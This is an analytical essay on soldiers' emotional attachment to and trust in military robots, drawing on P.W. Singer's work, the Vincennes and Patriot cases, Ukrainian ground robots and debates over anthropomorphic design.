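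Ukraine also differs from Iraq in that the soldiers who look after a robot are often not the ones it saves. In Iraq, an American team drove its own robot, hosed it down and sometimes slept beside it. In Ukraine, specialised units often run the robots. At NC13, mechanics prepare them in a workshop while operators control them from screens in a command centre. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a whole battalion for ground robots, and about 19 in 20 of its robot tasks are logistics or evacuation. A soldier who gets ammunition from a robot, or is evacuated by one, may see it only that once.

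Losing a robot also has different consequences for the operator. When Jed's robot was destroyed, he came closer to having to walk up to a bomb himself. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were destroyed on the way to him, and the seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometre mission. Each time one was lost, another robot went next, rather than a person. That could weaken an operator's feelings for any one machine, even if each lasted for years.

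Carpenter's question about the robot "you worked with the longest" would be good to ask Khartia's operators, particularly those who were already driving when a robot lasted a dozen missions. Their unit and kind of work have presumably changed less than their robots' service life, so a difference between how they felt then and how they feel now would be fairly direct evidence that short service life affects attachment.

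## What the bonds mean for teams, trust and risk

In 2009, Singer told Live Science about an EOD (bomb-disposal) soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The website called this a "strange inverse" of the idea that robots would spare human lives, and attributed it to the bonds between soldiers and their machines.

Hugh Gusterson's review in American Scientist identifies the robot as a PackBot, but neither account names the soldier or gives his reasons. Singer mentioned a run under machine-gun fire again in a 2020 Task & Purpose interview, *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI*. This time the machine was stuck in the mud, and the printed interview describes it as a "utility task vehicle", which normally means a small off-road buggy. An editor inserted those words, perhaps after misreading an abbreviation for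 a ground robot. Singer may also have had a second incident in mind.

### What a robot is worth

Dividing the robot's price by the money value that officials put on preventing one death gives the risk of death above which fetching the robot is no longer worthwhile. American regulators use such a value to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) set it at $5.8 million. Singer priced the PackBot at $150,000.

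$150,000 ÷ $5,800,000 ≈ 0.026

On price alone, the run was worth making if it added less than a 2.6% risk of death, or about 1 in 39. The department also told its analysts to try values of $3.2 million and $8.4 million, which give limits of 1 in 21 and 1 in 56. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025. That would lower the limit to about 1 in 95, though it compares a recent value with a price from the Iraq war. For a $5,000 MARCBOT, the 2008 figure gives a limit of roughly 1 in 1,160.

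Even these limits are generous, because they assume that the soldier reaches the robot, that it still works perfectly and that he can't be wounded. If the damage had halved the PackBot's value, the limit would fall to about 1 in 77. Running 50 metres under machine-gun fire may well be more dangerous than that, and he presumably also had to carry the 42-pound robot back.

Affection may not be the only reason for the run. The robot's price alone may not justify the risk, but the robot would also have had work to do the next day. In *Walking the 'lonely walk.' Who is EOD?* (McCullough, 2012), a soldier called Conard, from an EOD unit in Afghanistan, says, "There's no one else out there. It's just you." He is describing what happens when the robot breaks down or can't reach the bomb, and he has to put on the bomb suit and go himself.

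By Singer's figures, a team dealt with about two devices a day, so a week without a robot would mean approaching about fourteen on foot. If each approach carried a 1 in 500 risk of death (an invented figure), the week's risk would be about 2.8%, slightly more than the robot's full price could justify. A soldier who felt nothing for the machine might therefore run to rescue it, especially at a remote outpost with no spare. He would have had less reason to do so near Baghdad, where the army's repair shop could replace a wrecked robot within hours.

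He may also have wanted to keep the robot from the enemy. Live Science reported in the same article that Iraqi insurgents were targeting bomb-disposal robots and capturing some for their own use. Or he may have acted without weighing the risks, as people under fire sometimes do.

The run would be much better evidence of attachment if the soldier had known that an identical robot was waiting in the truck, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the soldier had such a choice. Scooby-Doo's technician had roughly that choice in the repair shop and still wanted the old robot.

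### Robots as teammates

Even if the soldier loved his robot, he may not have trusted it. Trust is an expectation of what a machine can and will do, and reliance is acting on what it does. The soldier can't have been relying on the robot while he ran, because it was out of action. The Marine who told González about his "obnoxious" robot had no affection for it and expected, fairly accurately, that it would drive into a ditch. A team can dislike and distrust its robot and still rely on it if the alternative is for someone to walk up to the bomb alone.

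Trusting a remote-controlled robot mostly means trusting that its hardware will work, including its radio link and gripper. Trust is harder when the robot makes choices, as robots do in Singer's account of future teams. In Wilson Quarterly he describes the "warfighters' associate", a project that the Navy robotics pioneer H. R. "Bart" Everett hoped to bring into use within ten to twenty years. People and robots would share information and coordinate their actions. Everett expected soldiers to accept the robot as "an equal partner in a human-robot team", much as a handler accepts a police dog.

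The handler and dog illustrate divided labour better than equality. The handler gives the orders, but the dog does something the handler can't and decides some of the details for itself. Handlers often love their dogs, too, but Everett based the robot's acceptance on its "sufficient capability" and didn't mention affection.

In another military-funded project, the soldier would call a play from a "playbook", like a quarterback in American football, and the robots would carry it out, with some freedom to adapt if the situation changed. A Pentagon request to the robotics industry in 2006 gave the example of entering a house. One member of the team kicks in the door and pulls back, the next goes in low and moves left, and another goes in high and moves right. If the one going left is a robot, the soldier behind it needs to know that it will go left and what might make it do something else, but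 he doesn't need to like it.

The army's Future Combat Systems plan had two people supervising ten land robots, but Singer reports that operators' performance fell by an average of 50% when they controlled two drones instead of one. Soldiers therefore couldn't simply watch the robots and correct them, which created pressure to let the machines decide more for themselves, and so to trust them with more.

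David Bruemmer, a scientist at the Idaho National Laboratory who specialised in how people and robots work together, told Singer that trust was "a huge issue for robot performance". Singer explains trust as a proper sense of what the other can do and correct expectations of what it will do. Yet he reports that Bruemmer found novices tended to make the best use of robots, because they trusted the machines' autonomy most and let them work without interfering.

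Novices are unlikely to have had the most accurate idea of a robot they had just met. More likely, the robots were good at their tasks and more experienced people kept interfering. If the robots had been worse, the novices' willingness to leave them alone would have been a handicap. Singer gives no numbers and doesn't describe the tasks, so the finding is hard to apply to a bomb-disposal team.

Affection and reliance may develop differently. Carpenter's operators were more likely to name a robot the longer they had worked with it, whereas Bruemmer's novices were most willing to rely on one at the start. The people and machines were different, so the comparison is loose, but a soldier could well grow fonder of a robot over a year while becoming less willing to leave it unsupervised.

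Bruemmer predicted that robots would eventually have "dynamic autonomy", with a longer or shorter "leash" depending on their human teammates' experience and trust. That would be sensible if people judged accurately how far to trust a robot, but the people in Singer's best-known examples did not.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The ship carried Aegis, a computer system for defense against missiles and aircraft. According to Singer, the airliner was keeping a steady course and speed and broadcasting a signal that identified it as civilian. Aegis nevertheless displayed it with an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter, a plane half its size. Engineers had designed the system for fighting Soviet bombers over the open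 North Atlantic, where there would be few airliners to misidentify.

Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, the least autonomous of its four settings, and people still had to authorise the shot. In Singer's account, none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the computer. He thinks they trusted it more than the data in front of them.

Singer also says that the Vincennes could fire without permission from more senior officers in the fleet, which any other ship would have needed, because the Navy trusted a crew with Aegis more than a crew without it. The computer's presence therefore removed an outside check, and the crew didn't provide one themselves. Singer mentions that the captain had a reputation for being overly aggressive. This makes the case a less clear example of over-reliance than Singer suggests, since an aggressive captain might have fired on a doubtful contact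 even with an older system.

His other case is from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft after classifying them as Iraqi rockets. The crews had only a few seconds to decide. Singer treats this as much the same failure, in which people could overrule the computer but were unwilling to because they considered it quicker and better. But a person with a few seconds may go along with a machine simply because there isn't time to do anything else. Judging better when to trust the computer would have helped the Vincennes crew, who had evidence to weigh, but the Patriot crews might have needed more time just as much as better judgment.

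Singer doesn't suggest that anyone was fond of Aegis or the Patriot, so people can evidently rely wrongly on a weapon system without being attached to it. Soldiers did give an affectionate nickname to one automatic weapon, a radar-guided gun that shot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. They called it R2-D2, after the Star Wars robot it resembled, but Singer doesn't connect the nickname with how much they relied on the gun.

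People can also rely on a computer because they fear the consequences of ignoring it. In his 2009 discussion on The WELL, Singer described a problem a military lawyer had raised. If a commander ignores a computer's advice and things go well, everyone congratulates him on showing that humans are smarter than machines. But if casualties are higher than the computer's plan predicted, the lawyer thought the military might have to consider prosecuting him for a war crime. A commander who knew this might follow advice he thought was wrong. In 2020 Singer told Task & Purpose that a system that recommends routes according to expected casualties was "a court-martial waiting to happen".

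Singer did not say that affection caused any of these failures. In the Wilson Quarterly excerpt, he tells the story of the dead PackBot at the start and discusses trust much later, without connecting them. Carpenter did worry, in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, that a soldier might hesitate to use a robot he had feelings for. González describes observers who ask what will happen when the machines are more autonomous and look more human, if soldiers already bond with clunky remote-controlled ones. These worries are reasonable, but a soldier who kept his favourite robot out of danger would be relying on it too little rather than too much.

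### From Scooby Doo 2 to *Burn-In*

In the chapter he cut from *Wired for War*, Singer jokes that his Roomba, Scooby Doo 2, honours the original by patrolling his floors for dust bunnies that "threaten to ambush our way of life". He passed the name on to a different machine, which is the reverse of what Scooby-Doo's technician did.

Singer returned to the subject in *Burn-In*, his 2020 novel with August Cole, in which FBI agent Lara Keegan works with a robot called TAMS (tactical autonomous mobility system). Singer told Task & Purpose that TAMS was Siri or Alexa "moved slightly forward", in a more advanced version of the robots Boston Dynamics had filmed doing parkour. He called it "a tool", like a car or a toaster, and the book never calls it a character.

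Keegan used to operate robots in the Marines and knows their faults. Singer says she warns herself not to be like the people who held funerals for PackBots or ran out under fire to rescue a machine. But he says she finds herself trusting TAMS and interacting with it differently as the story proceeds. He connects the old stories of attachment with trust more closely here than in the Wilson Quarterly excerpt. He also expects readers to start treating TAMS as a character, because "we humans can't help ourselves".

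Reviewers disagreed about how much affection there is between Keegan and her robot, TAMS. Steve Leonard, in the Modern War Institute's *P.W. Singer and August Cole, Burn-In*, compared the pair to a boy and his telepathic dog in a Harlan Ellison story, and concluded that "love is a woman and her robot". Christopher Ankersen wrote more about trust. In his reading, Keegan's experience with robots has left her jaded, but she can't stop a man bent on destroying the network without relying on machines, including TAMS. On that reading, she relies on the robot mainly because she has to, whether or not she is fond of it.

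The novel has twenty-eight pages of notes, and Singer insists that all its technology exists or is at the prototype stage. This supports its account of what machines can do. But Singer and his co-author invented Keegan's change of heart, so it shows what Singer thinks would happen to an experienced operator and is not evidence that it does happen.

In the same interview, Singer said the US military had concluded that its uncrewed systems had the same right of self-defence as crewed ones. By his account, the Air Force held that a drone could respond with a missile if someone merely aimed a targeting radar at it. The soldier who ran under fire to save a robot risked his own life, but this rule could let the military kill someone else to save a machine, even if nobody involved was attached to it.

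Singer's more recent work is mostly about how people and machines should divide up the fighting. Singer (2025) wrote in *An Army of Humans and Machines Working Together* that the army's future technologies would work for soldiers, work alongside them, and replace them in certain roles. He had told Task & Purpose that the most important question about such teams was how to train the humans.

In a June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, he argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He thinks political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let an AI's advice override it. He sees more danger in how people and AI interact, including arms races, deception and leaders' overconfidence about weapons they don't yet understand.

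This is somewhat in tension with the Vincennes case, where 18 trained people deferred to a computer. Singer could answer that a president has longer to think than a radar operator. But he also warns that new hypersonic weapons could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to under ten. Leaders would still have far longer than the Patriot crews had, but they would be closer to the conditions in which Singer says people stopped questioning their machines.

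The same essay describes Chinese war games in which participants practise distorting what an opponent's AI perceives. If trust means having correct expectations of a machine, an enemy can suddenly make those expectations wrong. Long experience with the machine might then increase the danger, because its operators would have good reasons to rely on it.

### Whether to design for attachment

The disagreement over design is about whether military robots should invite soldiers to treat them as comrades. Those who see some benefit argue mainly that a robot might be easier to work with if soldiers could read its intentions using the skills they already use with people. Cappuccio et al. explore how anthropomorphism, treating a thing as if it had human traits, could "enable and improve natural communication" between soldiers and autonomous machines. For example, a soldier following a robot through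 a door might understand its intentions sooner if it turned its head before its body.

This is a reason to make robots easy to read, which doesn't require making them lovable. A robot's head could also mislead soldiers if they assumed the robot saw whatever it was facing. An operator who is fond of a robot may look after it better, though Carpenter's interviewee Wade looked after Fido for his own safety.

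The case against these bonds starts with the soldier who ran through gunfire for a robot. If soldiers will risk their lives for a robot, or refuse to put it in danger, it no longer does what the army bought it for. An article in War on the Rocks warns that attributing human characteristics to AI can expose soldiers to "considerable physical and psychological risks", but says designers should also take account of the good effects.

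Some experimental evidence supports the worry. The University of South Australia (2019) reported that participants working with a personified robot took on more work themselves, accepted more personal risk and stopped before putting the robot in danger. Those who used the robots little or not at all achieved about as much overall as the teams that used them, because they worked harder. An army that checked only whether the job got done would miss the extra work and risk. But the risks in an experiment can't have been comparable to machine-gun fire, and Carpenter's operators said that danger to the robot did not change their decisions.

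In *Saving Private Robot*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2022) examined the risks and advantages, and noted that nobody had systematically investigated how soldiers think and feel about robots on the battlefield. Johnson expects anthropomorphism to play a critical role in tactical operations and asks which designs would keep its advantages while limiting its risks. Both seek a balance, which seems sensible, but much depends on how much control designers have.

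Designers may not have much control over whether soldiers bond with robots. Nobody designed the PackBot to be lovable, but soldiers still named it. Leaving faces off future robots might prevent some attachment, but evidently not all of it.

It would be easier to remove the practical reasons for risking a life to save a robot. A team with a spare can abandon the first machine, and Ukrainian units already send another robot when they lose one. Commanders could decide in advance when to leave a robot behind, so that nobody has to make that choice under fire. These measures would help whether the soldier who ran the 50 metres loved his PackBot or just didn't want to walk up to the next bomb without it.
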